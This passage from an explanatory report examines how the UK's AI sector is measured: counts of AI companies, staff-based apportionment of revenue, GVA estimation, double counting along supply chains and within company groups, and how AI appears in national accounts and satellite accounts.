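WAIFinder, a database from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding agency, offers a partial check on the official count. It lists 3,280 organisations connected with AI, including companies, universities and business incubators. Ashraf and colleagues at the University of Cambridge started from this database, removed the incubators and funding bodies, and used glass.ai to find newer companies. They also checked registration dates and status against Companies House and LinkedIn. This produced their list of 4,392 organisations, of which 3,914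 were still active at the end of 2024.

Their yearly figures for registrations and closures also make it possible to calculate how many companies were active at the end of each earlier year.

| Year | UK government list | Ashraf and colleagues, active organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,170 | 3,625 |
| 2023 | 3,713 | 3,796 |
| 2024 | 5,862 | 3,914 |

The government's count of AI companies and the count by Ashraf and colleagues differ by only 2% for 2023, but the government's is 50% higher for 2024. The trends in company formation also differ. According to the government's 2024 edition, 2023 was a record year, with about 650 new AI companies. Ashraf and colleagues found 258 for 2023, down from 425 in 2022.

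Differences in scope explain little of this gap. The Cambridge data includes universities, but Britain has fewer than 200, and leaving them out would widen the gap. The government's list has more long-established companies, such as BT and IBM, but it also has more new ones. It includes 4,942 companies registered since 2011, while Ashraf and colleagues found about 3,900 over roughly the same period, even counting those that later closed. More likely, the government's contractors gathered much more web data for 2024 and picked up many companies that had recently started to describe their products as AI. Ashraf and colleagues were updating an older database, so their count is probably too low for recent years. The government's count probably includes some companies whose AI is mostly marketing. It is hard to say which count is closer to the truth.

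The government's digital and technologies statistics also cover 10,972 companies in "frontier technologies", which include AI, but the government warns against using these statistics to estimate the size of any single technology.

The close match for 2023 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams relied on glass.ai. Two lists can show how complete each one is if different people make them by different methods. Suppose one list has 4,000 AI companies, another has 3,000, and 2,400 names appear on both. The longer list includes 80% of the companies on the shorter one, so its recall is probably about 80% and the true total about 5,000. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. If both lists tend to miss the same companies, the overlap is too large and the method overestimates recall. This would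 probably happen with two lists that both depend on glass.ai. A list that started from job adverts or tax records would be a better test.

Ashraf and colleagues also projected that their own list would reach 4,651 organisations by 2030, including those that have closed, with an upper estimate of 4,979. Even the upper estimate is almost 900 below the number of companies the government counted in 2024.

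## Assigning revenue and jobs in companies that do more than AI

After listing the AI companies, the researchers decide how much of each one to count. They count dedicated companies in full, but for diversified companies they have to estimate the share of revenue and jobs due to AI, a step statisticians call apportionment. Most of the UK total depends on these estimates, because diversified companies supplied £19.0 billion of the £23.9 billion in AI revenue in 2024.

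### The staff rule

A diversified company's accounts give its total revenue but rarely its AI revenue, so the researchers work from staff numbers. According to the UK government's 2024 study, glass.ai's web data supplies an estimate of how many employees work on AI, and the researchers apportion revenue and GVA according to that estimate. The study prints no formula, but the natural reading is:

AI revenue = total revenue × (AI staff ÷ all staff)

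If revenue is assigned in proportion to staff, a company with £200 million in revenue and 1,000 staff, 50 of whom work on AI, has £10 million of AI revenue. This assumes that each AI worker brings in the company's average revenue per employee, £200,000.

Slatecheck has the equivalent of 12 full-time staff and sells £2 million of software a year. If it also ran a roofing crew of 28 people with sales of £3 million, 30% of its staff would work on AI, so the rule would count 30% of its £5 million revenue, or £1.5 million, as AI revenue. That is £500,000 too low. If it instead ran a tile wholesaler with 28 staff and sales of £38 million, the rule would count 30% of £40 million, or £12 million, which is six times what customers paid for the software.

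Salaries suggest that the headcount rule sometimes assigns too little revenue to AI. DSIT's 2023 edition reports a median advertised salary of £75,000 for AI engineers, about double the overall median of roughly £35,000, and employers presumably pay that much because they expect more from these staff. If the researchers split the £200 million company's revenue in proportion to pay instead of headcount, using those two salaries, its AI revenue would be about £20 million instead of £10 million.

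The rule can also credit AI with revenue that has nothing to do with AI products. Suppose a bank has 30,000 staff and £9 billion in revenue, and 300 of those staff build its fraud-detection models. While the bank sells no AI, the study leaves it out. If it started selling one small AI tool for £1 million a year, the study would class it as a diversified company. A web search for AI staff would probably find all 300, and the rule would then assign 1% of the bank's revenue, £90 million, to AI. The study's description of its method doesn't mention any attempt to separate staff who build products for sale from staff who build tools for their own employer.

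Foreign ownership also complicates the estimates. In 2023, companies headquartered abroad earned 65% of the AI revenue at diversified companies and employed 54% of the AI staff. A British subsidiary may develop software that a sister company sells from another country, or sell software written abroad. Its revenue then depends partly on how the group divides income among its subsidiaries, so any oddity in that division also affects the AI estimate.

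### How much depends on the AI staff count

Glass.ai's staff estimates depend on how companies and their employees describe jobs online. Consultancies are hard to measure this way because the same person may advise one client on AI and another on payroll software. By 2023 EY and Capgemini were among the ten diversified companies with the most AI staff, and DSIT linked the growth of such teams to OpenAI's launch of a business version of ChatGPT that August.

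Suppose one in five of the estimated 55,524 AI staff at diversified companies did not really work on AI. Since revenue is proportional to staff, the true revenue would be £15.2 billion, a fifth less than the estimated £19.0 billion. The £3.8 billion difference is more than three quarters of the £4.9 billion that all 3,292 dedicated companies earned. The table shows what several such errors would do to the totals for the whole sector.

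| AI staff estimate at diversified companies | True AI staff there | Sector revenue | Sector GVA | Sector jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56,000 | £23.9bn | £11.8bn | 86,000 |
| 25% too high | 44,000 | £20.1bn | £9.9bn | 75,000 |
| 50% too high | 37,000 | £17.6bn | £8.6bn | 68,000 |
| 20% too low | 69,000 | £28.7bn | £14.2bn | 100,000 |

If the researchers counted too many AI staff at diversified companies, the error would be hard to spot in the published averages. Their revenue and GVA estimates for those companies would be too high by the same proportion, so the averages per worker would hardly change. Dividing by staff gives about £342,000 of revenue and £173,000 of GVA per AI worker at diversified companies, compared with about £160,000 and £71,000 at dedicated ones.

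The £342,000 for diversified companies is an average of revenue per head across whole companies, weighted towards those with the most AI staff. The rule would give the same figure if those staff sold nothing, so it isn't evidence that AI workers are twice as productive at diversified companies. Company size probably explains much of the gap. In the UK government's first study, medium-sized diversified companies had about £131,000 of revenue per AI worker and medium-sized dedicated ones £124,000, and the figures for small and micro companies were similarly close. Large diversified companies had £251,000, less than the £672,000 at the 14 large dedicated ones.

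Most of the uncertainty comes from the 296 large diversified companies. Subtracting the revenue of large dedicated companies from that of all large companies gives them £17.9 billion in AI revenue, 75% of the sector's total.

### Better ways to divide a company

An alternative is to ask companies what they earn from AI. The UK researchers have partly done this, and in 2023 they combined survey answers with staff estimates to work out each diversified company's AI share. However, the first study described its survey sample as small and skewed towards smaller businesses, which account for very little of the revenue. Detailed answers from 100 of the 296 large diversified companies would probably improve the revenue estimate more than a thousand answers from micro businesses.

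Asking companies for their AI revenue would not solve everything. A software company that adds an AI assistant to an accounting package and raises the price from £50 to £60 a month could report £10 of monthly AI revenue per customer, £60, or nothing if it treats the assistant as a feature. The researchers would need to specify which figure they wanted. I would start with the £10 because it is closest to what customers pay for the AI, although this method fails if the company adds the assistant without changing the price.

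Analysts can also apply an AI share to a whole country's spending without listing or examining individual companies. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this for EU countries, with shares derived from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. If 5% of an industry's patents were for AI, for instance, an analyst might treat 5% of its research spending as AI research. This relies on much the same assumption as the staff rule, in this case that an AI patent costs as much in research as an average patent. A drug company's other patents may cost far more than its AI patents.

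### Counting whole companies

The researchers count all the revenue and jobs of dedicated companies as AI because they assume these companies do nothing else. The 2023 edition ranks Lendable, a peer-to-peer lending platform, sixth among dedicated companies by AI employment. Lendable may well depend on AI to choose its borrowers, but its customers pay for loans, and the method counts all of that income as AI revenue.

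A change in a company's non-AI sales can also move it from one category to the other. With its roofing crew, Slatecheck earns £2 million from software and £3 million from roofs, so it is a diversified company with £1.5 million of AI revenue under the staff rule. If its roofing sales fell to £1.9 million, software would become its main source of revenue and Slatecheck would become a dedicated company. Its AI revenue would rise from £1.5 million to £3.9 million, and its AI jobs from 12 to 40, although only its roofing sales had changed. The researchers also review company descriptions by hand, which might prevent such a switch, but any rule with two categories has a boundary like this.

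The jobs total therefore adds the whole staff of dedicated companies (30,667) to an estimate of the AI staff alone at diversified ones (55,524).

The UK government's digital and technologies statistics, published in June 2026, include all of a company's employees, turnover and GVA, even if only part of its business is in the relevant technology. They cover 10,972 companies in six "frontier technologies": AI, cyber security, quantum technologies, semiconductors, engineering biology and advanced connectivity. In 2024 these companies had about 637,000 employees, £237 billion in turnover and £70 billion in GVA. If a company has 10,000 staff and 200 of them work on AI, the AI sector study counts the 200, while the June 2026 statistics count all 10,000.

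DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* (2026) breaks down results by company size rather than by whether companies are dedicated or diversified. The studies of the six technologies classify companies in different ways, and the quantum study doesn't subdivide them at all, so no common breakdown into dedicated and diversified companies was possible.

The accompanying technical report, DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Economic Statistics* (2026), describes one form of apportionment, but it works between companies, not within them. The official business register holds staff and turnover figures for "enterprises", and one enterprise can contain several registered companies. When only some of those companies are on a technology list, the statisticians divide the enterprise's total equally among all its companies. If an enterprise had 1,000 staff and four companies, one of them an AI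 laboratory with 40 people, the laboratory would be assigned 250 staff. DSIT concedes that the effects of this assumption "could be quite large".

Turnover per employee across the 10,972 companies is about £372,000, close to the £342,000 per AI worker at diversified AI companies. The two figures would probably be close if the £342,000 mostly reflected what large technology companies earn per employee, whether or not that employee works on AI.

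Counting whole companies avoids having to guess who works on AI, but it includes the parts of those companies that have nothing to do with AI. Since the AI list is one of the six lists, the AI companies probably employ between 86,000 and 637,000 people in total. That range is too wide to be much use, but it shows how much the UK's AI jobs figure depends on the decision to apportion jobs.

### Estimating value added

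GVA is harder to estimate than revenue because most companies don't publish enough to calculate it. In theory, the researchers can calculate it by adding up a company's operating profit, staff pay, depreciation and amortisation (the yearly charges for equipment and for assets such as software). If Slatecheck pays its staff £900,000, charges £100,000 for depreciation and makes an operating profit of £200,000, its GVA is £1.2 million, the same as its revenue minus its purchases.

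In the 2023 study, only 235 of the 3,713 companies had filed accounts with all of these items. The researchers modelled the other 94% with the help of survey data. Of the 235 companies, 70 (30%) had negative GVA, because their operating losses were larger than their wage bills and other charges combined. The study also puts the proportion at 2%, which seems to be the same 70 companies divided by the whole list, as if every other company had positive GVA.

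According to DSIT's appendix to the first study, the researchers modelled GVA for 2022 by estimating GVA per full-time worker from company accounts, web data and survey answers, then using those estimates to calculate GVA for the remaining companies. This kind of model can give badly wrong figures for start-ups. A company with three staff, £40,000 in revenue and £100,000 in bills for computing and rent has a GVA of minus £60,000, but a model that assumed £50,000 of GVA per worker would give it £150,000.

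Something like this may explain an odd result in the 2024 figures for dedicated companies.

| Size of dedicated company | Companies | Revenue | GVA | GVA as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 24 | £2,491m | £1,301m | 52% |
| Medium | 171 | £1,315m | £354m | 27% |
| Small | 383 | £755m | £235m | 31% |
| Micro | 2,714 | £339m | £282m | 83% |

The smallest companies appear to keep 83p of every £1 of revenue after paying their suppliers, while medium-sized ones keep 27p. The average micro company would then spend only about £21,000 a year on computing, rent, software and everything else it buys. That is plausible for a consultant working from home but not for a start-up training its own models. In the first study, by contrast, micro companies, including both dedicated and diversified ones, had negative GVA of £147 million on revenue of £231 million.

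The micro figure hardly affects the sector total. If micro companies had the same ratio as medium-sized ones, the UK's £11.8 billion would fall by about £190 million, or less than 2%. The figure is more worrying as a possible sign of problems with the model. Between 2023 and 2024, the GVA of dedicated companies rose by £1.0 billion, but their revenue rose by only £0.4 billion. Both figures can be right only if these companies cut their purchases from about £3.3 billion to £2.7 billion while selling more. A change in the model or its data seems more likely.

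The June 2026 statistics have firmer data for large companies. DSIT used the Annual Business Survey, which asks firms directly about their sales and purchases. The survey covered only 3.4% of enterprises in the digital and technologies sector, but those enterprises employed 52.1% of the staff. For the rest, DSIT estimated GVA by multiplying turnover by the median ratio of GVA to turnover in each size band. Frontier technology companies with fewer than 250 staff ended up with about 8p of GVA per £1 of turnover, compared with 36p for dedicated AI companies of that size in the AI study. The groups differ, since the frontier list includes biotechnology companies with long research programmes, but a gap that large suggests neither ratio is reliable for small companies.

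### Counting people instead of companies

A statistics office could avoid apportionment by using a census, labour force survey or payroll records to count AI workers by occupation, wherever they work. This would include the bank's 300 fraud modellers and exclude the receptionists at dedicated AI companies. But if the list of occupations didn't distinguish AI engineers from other programmers, the count would miss AI workers, much as counts based on industry codes miss AI companies.

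Job advertisements are quicker to collect. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) trained a program to identify AI vacancies, which made up roughly 0.1% of the vacancies in its data, according to its *Dutch AI monitor 2024*. Staff had to label the training examples by hand, and a random sample would have been almost useless because 10,000 vacancies would have contained only about ten for AI. The UK's 86,139 AI jobs are about 0.4% of employment in British companies. The two percentages are hard to compare because they come from different countries and use different definitions, and because advertisements measure hiring, not employment. For example, a bank that replaces 15 of its 300 modellers in a year and a start-up that grows from 5 engineers to 20 might each place 15 advertisements.

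The table shows which people each method would normally include.

| Person | UK company method | Occupation count | Job advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist at a dedicated AI company | Yes | No | No |
| AI engineer at a diversified company | Yes | Yes | Only if the employer advertised the post |
| Fraud modeller at a bank that sells no AI | No | Yes | Only if the employer advertised the post |
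| Founder who writes the company's AI software | Yes | Perhaps, if recorded as an engineer rather than a director | No |
| Marketing manager who uses a chatbot every day | No | No | Perhaps, if the advertisement mentions AI |

Some researchers would go further and define the industry itself by tracking where AI specialists work. *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell et al., 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, summarises a proposal by Jason Owen-Smith of the University of Michigan to use state administrative records to see which companies employ AI researchers. Julia Lane of New York University, who pioneered the approach, suggested tracking experts who attend AI conferences, since they probably drive more of the important innovations than the average new PhD. Tracking people in this way could pick up a secretive start-up with no useful website as soon as it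 hired a few known researchers.

The objections are mostly practical. Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania pointed to the lack of reliable, up-to-date data on individual AI professionals, and the economist Diane Coyle doubted that such labour-intensive methods could work on a large scale and quickly enough. The approach would also miss many people who build AI products but haven't done research, probably including everyone at Slatecheck. It seems better suited to finding the few companies that develop new AI methods than to counting the thousands that sell AI software.

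## Double counting of output along the supply chain

After assigning each company its AI revenue and jobs, researchers add up the figures. This is fairly safe for jobs, because most people have one employer. It is less reliable for revenue, because AI companies buy from one another, so several of them can report the same pound as revenue.

### A chain of four companies

Suppose a British cloud company imports a chip for £40 million and uses it to sell £70 million of computing to a model developer. The developer sells access to its model to an app maker for £90 million, and the app maker sells its app to the public for £120 million. The three companies buy no other inputs.

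The three British companies have £280 million of revenue between them, but the public has spent only £120 million. The £70 million for computing is counted three times, because the developer and the app maker both recover it in their prices. The £20 million that the developer adds is counted twice.

Value added avoids this repetition because it leaves out each company's purchases, but the result depends on how statisticians treat the chip.

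| Company (£ million) | Purchases | Revenue | Value added if the chip is used up | Value added if the chip is an investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Model developer | 70 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| App maker | 90 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 280 | 80 | 120 |

If the chip is a running cost, like electricity, the British companies add £80 million. That is the £120 million the public spent, minus the £40 million that went abroad for the chip.

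But chips usually last for several years, so national accountants record them as investment and no longer subtract the £40 million from the cloud company's sales. The total rises to £120 million. Adding up spending gives the same total, because the public spends £120 million and the £40 million of chip imports cancels out the £40 million of investment. Buying the chips therefore does not raise GDP by itself.

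The £80 million and the £120 million differ only in how they treat wear. Value added is "gross" when it is measured before subtracting wear on equipment. If the chip lost its value evenly over four years, the companies' value added after wear would be £110 million a year. If it were worthless after one year, the figure would be £80 million, the same as when the chip is counted as a running cost. Gross figures therefore overstate the value added by companies whose expensive chips go out of date quickly.

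If a British factory had made the chip, revenue would be £320 million and value added £160 million, because there would be no import to subtract. Britain is closer to the case where the chip is imported. The UK government counted £7.3 billion of imports of AI-related goods in 2024, including £4.2 billion of processors, and £2.8 billion of exports. These categories also include chips and computers unrelated to AI.

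Total revenue also depends on how ownership is divided among companies. If the three British companies merged, they would report £120 million instead of £280 million, with the same staff, app and customers, and their combined value added would not change.

The AI sector had £23.9 billion of revenue and £11.8 billion of GVA in 2024. The £12.1 billion difference is roughly what the companies spent on running costs other than staff, so it is a rough upper limit on the double counting. The true amount is probably well below that, since much of the money goes to landlords, foreign cloud providers and other suppliers that are not on the list. Working out how far below would require data on sales between companies on the list, and the published report describes no step that removes those sales.

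The effect is easier to see for the whole economy. According to the UK government, companies in the digital and technologies sector had £408 billion of turnover in 2024, or 8.2% of all UK company turnover, and £158 billion of GVA, or 6.0% of the UK total. These figures imply that British companies together turn over about £5 trillion a year, in an economy with a total GVA of about £2.6 trillion. Dividing the AI sector's revenue by total UK GVA would make it 0.9% of the economy, whereas its GVA is 0.45% of that total.

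### A $25 coding tool

The $25 code generator in the example from Highfill and colleagues is part of an even shorter chain, in which the software company that buys it sells its own work for $100. Industry output, which adds up what both companies produced, is $125. GDP is $100, and the BEA economists reach it in three ways:

- Production: $125 of output, minus the $25 that the software company bought from the AI provider.
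- Spending: the customer's $100, which counts as investment in software.
- Income: $75 in pay ($20 at the AI provider and $55 at the software company) plus $25 in operating surplus, roughly profit before depreciation.

The AI provider's $25 is already inside the $100, because the software company has to recover the cost of the tool from its customer.

This result depends on how long the contract lasts. Highfill and colleagues assume that the $25 pays for three months, which makes it a running cost. If it paid for several years, it would normally count as investment, like the chip. The software company's value added would then rise from $75 to $100, and GDP would be $125. Two companies using the same tool could therefore appear differently in the accounts if one pays quarterly and the other buys a multi-year licence.

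Two other examples show that outsourcing can raise industry output without raising GDP. In one, a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer service program, and the firm spends $20 of that on rent, electricity and other supplies. Industry output is $120 and GDP is $100. In the other, the telecommunications company develops the program itself with its existing resources. National accountants record $50 of investment in research and $50 in software, so output and GDP are both $100.

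A sector study based on sales would count the software firm's $100 in the first case and nothing in the second, since the telecommunications company sells no AI. If businesses started buying programs they used to write themselves, the measured AI sector would grow even if the programs were identical.

### Sales inside one company group

Many large companies consist of dozens of legally separate companies that charge one another for their work. The usual way to avoid double counting is to consolidate their accounts. *Consolidated turnover*, a definition from the French statistics office Insee, describes this as adding up the turnover of a group's companies and deducting the sales between its subsidiaries. Suppose a group's laboratory charges its sales company £100 million for research, and the sales company earns £150 million from customers. Together the two report £250 million of turnover,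 but the group's consolidated turnover is £150 million.

Researchers who work from a register of companies see a group's subsidiaries separately, so they may count sales between subsidiaries twice. The official business register doesn't solve this problem, because it records turnover for each enterprise and, as DSIT explains, a group can contain several enterprises. A total would still include sales between enterprises in the same group.

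Google DeepMind has this kind of revenue. In its 2024 accounts, it describes its business as providing research and development services to other companies in the Alphabet group. The UK government lists it among the companies that added most to Britain's AI revenue that year. Whether this causes double counting depends on which Alphabet company pays. If the payer is a British company on the same list, the total could include the money again when that company sells a product based on the research. If the payer is abroad, the British total includes the money once, as an export, but a worldwide total would still include it twice.

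DeepMind's revenue shows what Alphabet pays for research done in London. No outside customer sets that price, so it could be far more or far less than the public spends on the products. The researchers' work is still British production and belongs in GVA.

### Companies in more than one sector

A different kind of double counting happens when someone adds up the totals for several sectors. According to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), Britain has 2,603 cyber security companies with £14.7 billion in revenue and £9.1 billion in GVA. Adding the AI sector's revenue would give £38.6 billion, but some companies belong to both sectors. One is Darktrace, which uses AI to detect attacks on computer networks and which the AI study gives as an example of an AI company. If both studies class such a company as dedicated, both totals include all of its revenue.

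When DSIT combined its lists for the six frontier technologies, it found 500 companies on more than one list and used their registration numbers to count each once. The 500 are less than 5% of the companies, but they could have a much larger share of the revenue if they include big IT and consulting firms. Removing duplicate companies does not remove sales from one listed company to another, so the combined list's £237 billion of turnover still includes those sales.

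Companies with several lines of business are harder to deal with. A consultancy might have 50 people who build AI systems and 50 who test networks for weaknesses. The AI study would count the first 50 and the cyber study the other 50. But if 20 people protect AI systems from attack, both studies could reasonably count them.

The government's cyber security researchers found 111 companies that sell protection for AI systems. Of these, 32 specialise in it, with an estimated £69.4 million in revenue and 417 staff. The other 79 sell it alongside other services. The 111 companies have about 14,720 people in cyber security jobs, but the researchers could not work out how many of them protect AI systems. The number of companies is also uncertain. The AI study labels 15% of its companies, about 880, as "AI security". Its labels cover companies that develop or apply a technology, so they include many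 that don't sell security.

Satellite accounts, which regroup the national accounts by theme, overlap by design. Highfill and colleagues explain that each of BEA's accounts stands alone, so a product can appear in more than one. They expect an AI account to share some activity, such as software production, with the existing digital economy account. The digital economy makes up 10.0% of American GDP. If AI made up 2% (an invented figure), adding the two shares would count the shared activity twice, so the true combined share would be between 10% and 12%, and probably close to 10%.

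### Money raised and money promised

The UK government's AI study also reports that dedicated AI companies raised £2.9 billion by selling shares in 2024, and that foreign companies announced 51 AI-related projects in Britain worth more than £15 billion. Both figures measure kinds of investment rather than output, so adding them to the £23.9 billion of revenue would give a meaningless total of more than £41.8 billion.

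If Slatecheck sells £3 million of new shares to a fund, it has more cash and the fund owns part of the company. Nobody has produced anything yet, so GDP does not change. Output appears later, when Slatecheck pays engineers to improve its software or buys computing from a cloud company. Statisticians will count that work when it happens, so including the £3 million as well would count it twice. Slatecheck might also spend the money abroad, or keep some of it for three years.

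DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Financial Statistics* (2026) warns against using this kind of fundraising data to estimate total business investment, because the data leave out loans, grants and shares issued by companies on the stock market. The £2.9 billion also leaves out diversified companies, which earn most of the sector's revenue, and any AI laboratory that a large company builds out of its profits.

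A few large deals can make up much of the total. In 2022, the lending platform Lendable sold £210 million of shares, the biggest such sale by an AI company between 2021 and 2023. It made up almost a tenth of the funding in 2022.

The £15 billion of inward investment consists of plans, mostly for infrastructure, by companies such as Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Companies can delay or cancel such projects, and usually spend the money over several years. Much of the money may also go abroad. If a £1 billion data centre contains £600 million of imported servers, building it adds at most £400 million to British GDP. Construction firms would produce most of that £400 million, although Highfill and colleagues acknowledge an argument for including data centre construction in an AI account. The projects should create about 6,500 jobs, at more than £2 million per job.

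The two figures can also overlap. A foreign company might buy £500 million of new shares in a British start-up, which spends the money on a data centre. Depending on how the researchers classify the deal, it could count as funding, inward investment or both. The study's examples of inward projects include a 2023 expansion by the company Lambda Automata, for which it cites an investor's announcement that the company had raised €6 million.

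Money can also circulate among the same companies. Suppose a chip maker buys £100 million of shares in a model developer. The developer spends £70 million of that money on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends £40 million on the chip maker's products. An analyst who added up funding, cloud revenue and chip sales would get £210 million from an original £100 million.

A measure of how much a country invests in AI should count what its businesses and governments spend on it. The OECD does this for EU countries by estimating spending on skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. This method could also count the same money twice, because an AI researcher's salary could fall under both skills and research.

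### When revenue is the better figure

Revenue is the natural measure of a market because it shows what customers pay, as long as it is added up at only one stage of the supply chain. In the chain of four companies, the market for AI apps is £120 million, the market for access to models is £90 million and the market for computing is £70 million. Each figure is correct by itself. A competition regulator checking whether one company dominated cloud computing would need the £70 million, not the cloud company's value added, which is a poor guide to how much customers buy.

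Revenue also shows more clearly than value added how much companies depend on a supplier. The cloud company's value added is only £30 million if the chip is a running cost, but if the cloud company shut down and the model developer could not find another supplier, the app maker would lose all £120 million of its sales.

For one company over time, revenue is usually the first figure to look at. If Slatecheck's sales grow from £2 million to £3 million, customers are buying more or paying more, and there is no double counting because only one company is counted. Its value added could fall in the same year because it spent more on computing. Revenue can still mislead when suppliers raise their prices. If the model developer charged the app maker £120 million instead of £90 million, and the app maker passed on the increase, the app maker's revenue would grow by 25% and its value added would stay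 at £30 million.

Revenue is also easier to find. Britain's business register updates the turnover of large businesses every year from surveys and takes the figures for many smaller businesses from VAT records, whereas GVA often has to be estimated with a model. The UK government's *Economic Estimates* (2024) uses GVA as the main measure for the digital sector because a GDP figure would need estimates of the taxes and subsidies on products, which are not available for each industry. GVA is the right choice for comparisons with GDP, but estimates of it can contain errors of their own.

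The cyber security study, for example, defines GVA as gross profit plus staff pay, depreciation and amortisation. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of sales, so it still includes the money that pays for office staff and rent. Suppose Slatecheck counts £600,000 of computing and drone pictures as direct costs, leaving a gross profit of £1.4 million. Adding £900,000 of pay and £100,000 of depreciation gives £2.4 million, which is more than its revenue and twice its true GVA of £1.2 million. The formula counts the pay twice and does not subtract the rent. The definition may only be loosely worded, since the AI sector study used operating profit, which avoids the problem.

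The published ratios of GVA to revenue differ enough to be worth checking. The cyber security companies have 62p of GVA for every £1 of revenue, and the AI companies have 49p. The June 2026 statistics imply only 30p for the six technologies combined, although more than half of the companies they cover come from the AI list. Those statistics count whole companies and use official survey data for the large ones, so the ratios should differ somewhat. But if 30p were right for AI, the sector's GVA in 2024 would be about £7 billion, not £11.8 billion.

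## AI in the national accounts

GDP already includes most of what AI companies produce, but national accountants record it under much broader headings, such as software, research and computer equipment, so the published tables don't show AI separately. A satellite account is meant to separate out AI output.

### Where AI sits in GDP now

The treatment of AI in GDP depends on who buys or makes it and how long they use it.

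| Activity | Treatment in GDP |
|---|---|
| A bank buys fraud-detection software that will last for years | Investment in software |
| A phone company develops its own customer service program | Investment in research and software |
| A laboratory works on better algorithms | Investment in research |
| A cloud company buys AI chips | Investment in computer equipment, minus any imports |
| A cloud company builds a data centre | Investment in buildings |
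| An insurer pays a monthly fee for a chatbot | A running cost, not added to GDP separately |
| A student pays a monthly fee for the same chatbot | Consumer spending |
| A student uses the free version | No consumer spending |

If a student pays a British AI company £20 for a chatbot subscription, consumer spending and GDP both rise by £20. If an insurer buys the same subscription, the AI company's value added rises but the insurer's falls by the same amount, unless the chatbot helps it to earn more or cut other costs. Businesses can therefore spend a lot more on AI without GDP rising much.

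An AI boom shows up in the published figures only as unusual growth in a broader category. The Star's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) reports that the British economy grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the information and communications sector contributed almost half of this growth. Within that sector, computer programming and consultancy output rose by 3.7% in three months. That industry includes both AI companies and makers of payroll systems, and the figures don't show which of them grew.

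Investment figures are no clearer. *AI and growth* (Allas, 2026) found that British business investment grew by 3.7% a year in real terms in the two years to mid-2026, up from 0.5% a year in the previous two years. It concluded that official data hint at AI's role but do not confirm it.

Changes in measurement can also look like growth. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a new measure of investment in digital infrastructure, which came to £11.2 billion in 2025. *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026) reported that this was three times the old measure, although investment fell by 4% that year. Anyone who compared the new figure with an old one for 2024 would have seen a large increase instead.

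### What the System of National Accounts 2025 changes

Britain still calculates GDP using the 2008 version of the System of National Accounts. According to the Office for National Statistics, that version treats software and research as assets but does not explicitly mention AI. Coyle and Poquiz, economists at the University of Cambridge, note that the 2025 version introduces AI as a distinct asset.

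Giving AI its own line in the national accounts won't by itself raise GDP, because AI software that companies keep for years already counts as investment. It will move some of that investment to the new line, so a country that follows the new rules could publish how much its businesses invest in AI. The line would cover less than most people think of as AI spending, because the working group that advised on the rules preferred to limit AI to software and leave out chips. BEA took a different view in January 2025, when Highfill and colleagues wrote that they saw AI as something that leads companies to invest in research, software and machinery, not as a type of asset itself.

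The new treatment of data will affect GDP more. The 2008 rules count a database as an asset but exclude the cost of collecting the data in it. Suppose Slatecheck's staff spent £100,000 worth of time photographing roofs to train its software. The 2008 rules treat that work as a cost, but the 2025 rules can count it as producing an asset, which would raise Slatecheck's GVA from £1.2 million to £1.3 million with no change in the business.

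*Data investment in the UK, 2024*, published by the UK government, puts public sector data investment at £47–48 billion, or 16% of the national total, which implies a total of roughly £300 billion. Counting data as investment would raise GDP by less than that, because national accountants already count software, databases and research. AI companies collect a lot of data, so their measured value added would probably rise more than most companies'.

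### How to build a satellite account

BEA builds a satellite account by choosing the relevant products in the supply and use tables, isolating the relevant share of each, and then tracing value added and jobs by industry. The table shows the arithmetic for an invented country, in billions of dollars.

| Product category | Total output | AI share | AI output | Value added per $1 of output | AI value added |
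|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and components | 50 | 40% | 20 | $0.50 | 10 |
| Software | 400 | 10% | 40 | $0.70 | 28 |
| Computing and data services | 300 | 20% | 60 | $0.50 | 30 |
| Research and development | 250 | 12% | 30 | $0.60 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 150 | | 86 |

The choice of products depends on the definition of AI. Highfill and colleagues suggest the four categories in the table. In June 2026, BEA's director, Arora, described the agency's work and listed data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use among the components of AI production. An account that broad would include construction firms and perhaps power stations, which the UK study does not count as AI companies.

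The total output column comes from official statistics, but the AI percentages have to come from elsewhere because no product category in the American tables contains only AI. If the AI share of software were 20% instead of 10%, the invented country's AI value added would be $114 billion, a third higher.

Highfill and colleagues looked for sources and found problems with all of them:

- American trade statistics have dozens of categories for semiconductors, but all of them mix AI chips with others.
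- A commercial firm, International Data Corporation, sells revenue figures for AI hardware and software, which BEA might not be able to afford.
- Chip makers such as Nvidia publish their revenue, but not always in the same detail each year, and they may not separate American production from foreign.
- An official survey of occupations counts data scientists, software testers and database architects, who also do work unrelated to AI.
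- A 2019 survey by the National Science Foundation found 2,590 companies that spent money on AI research, but it has not asked the question consistently since.

Setting the AI share from the occupation data would mean assuming, as the UK researchers did, that AI staff each bring in as much revenue as the average employee. Highfill and colleagues suggest using the occupation data as a ceiling, but the count would miss AI engineers whose employers report them as ordinary software developers, so even the ceiling could be too low.

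Once the shares are set, the supply and use tables show which industries made the products. Software companies might have produced $30 billion of the $40 billion of AI software, and banks the other $10 billion for their own use. If the software industry employs three people for every $1 million of output, the $30 billion corresponds to 90,000 jobs.

Estimates of AI's value added and jobs in the national accounts rely on industry averages. A company that trains large models may spend most of its revenue on computing and have very few staff for its size, so applying the software industry's averages would overstate both its value added and its jobs. Highfill and colleagues don't discuss this problem, probably because nobody can estimate the jobs without first knowing AI's share of each industry's output.

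New government surveys on AI would need many years to produce usable figures, according to *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026). A new satellite account also often takes years, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis typically needs money from Congress or another agency to build one.

### The British plan

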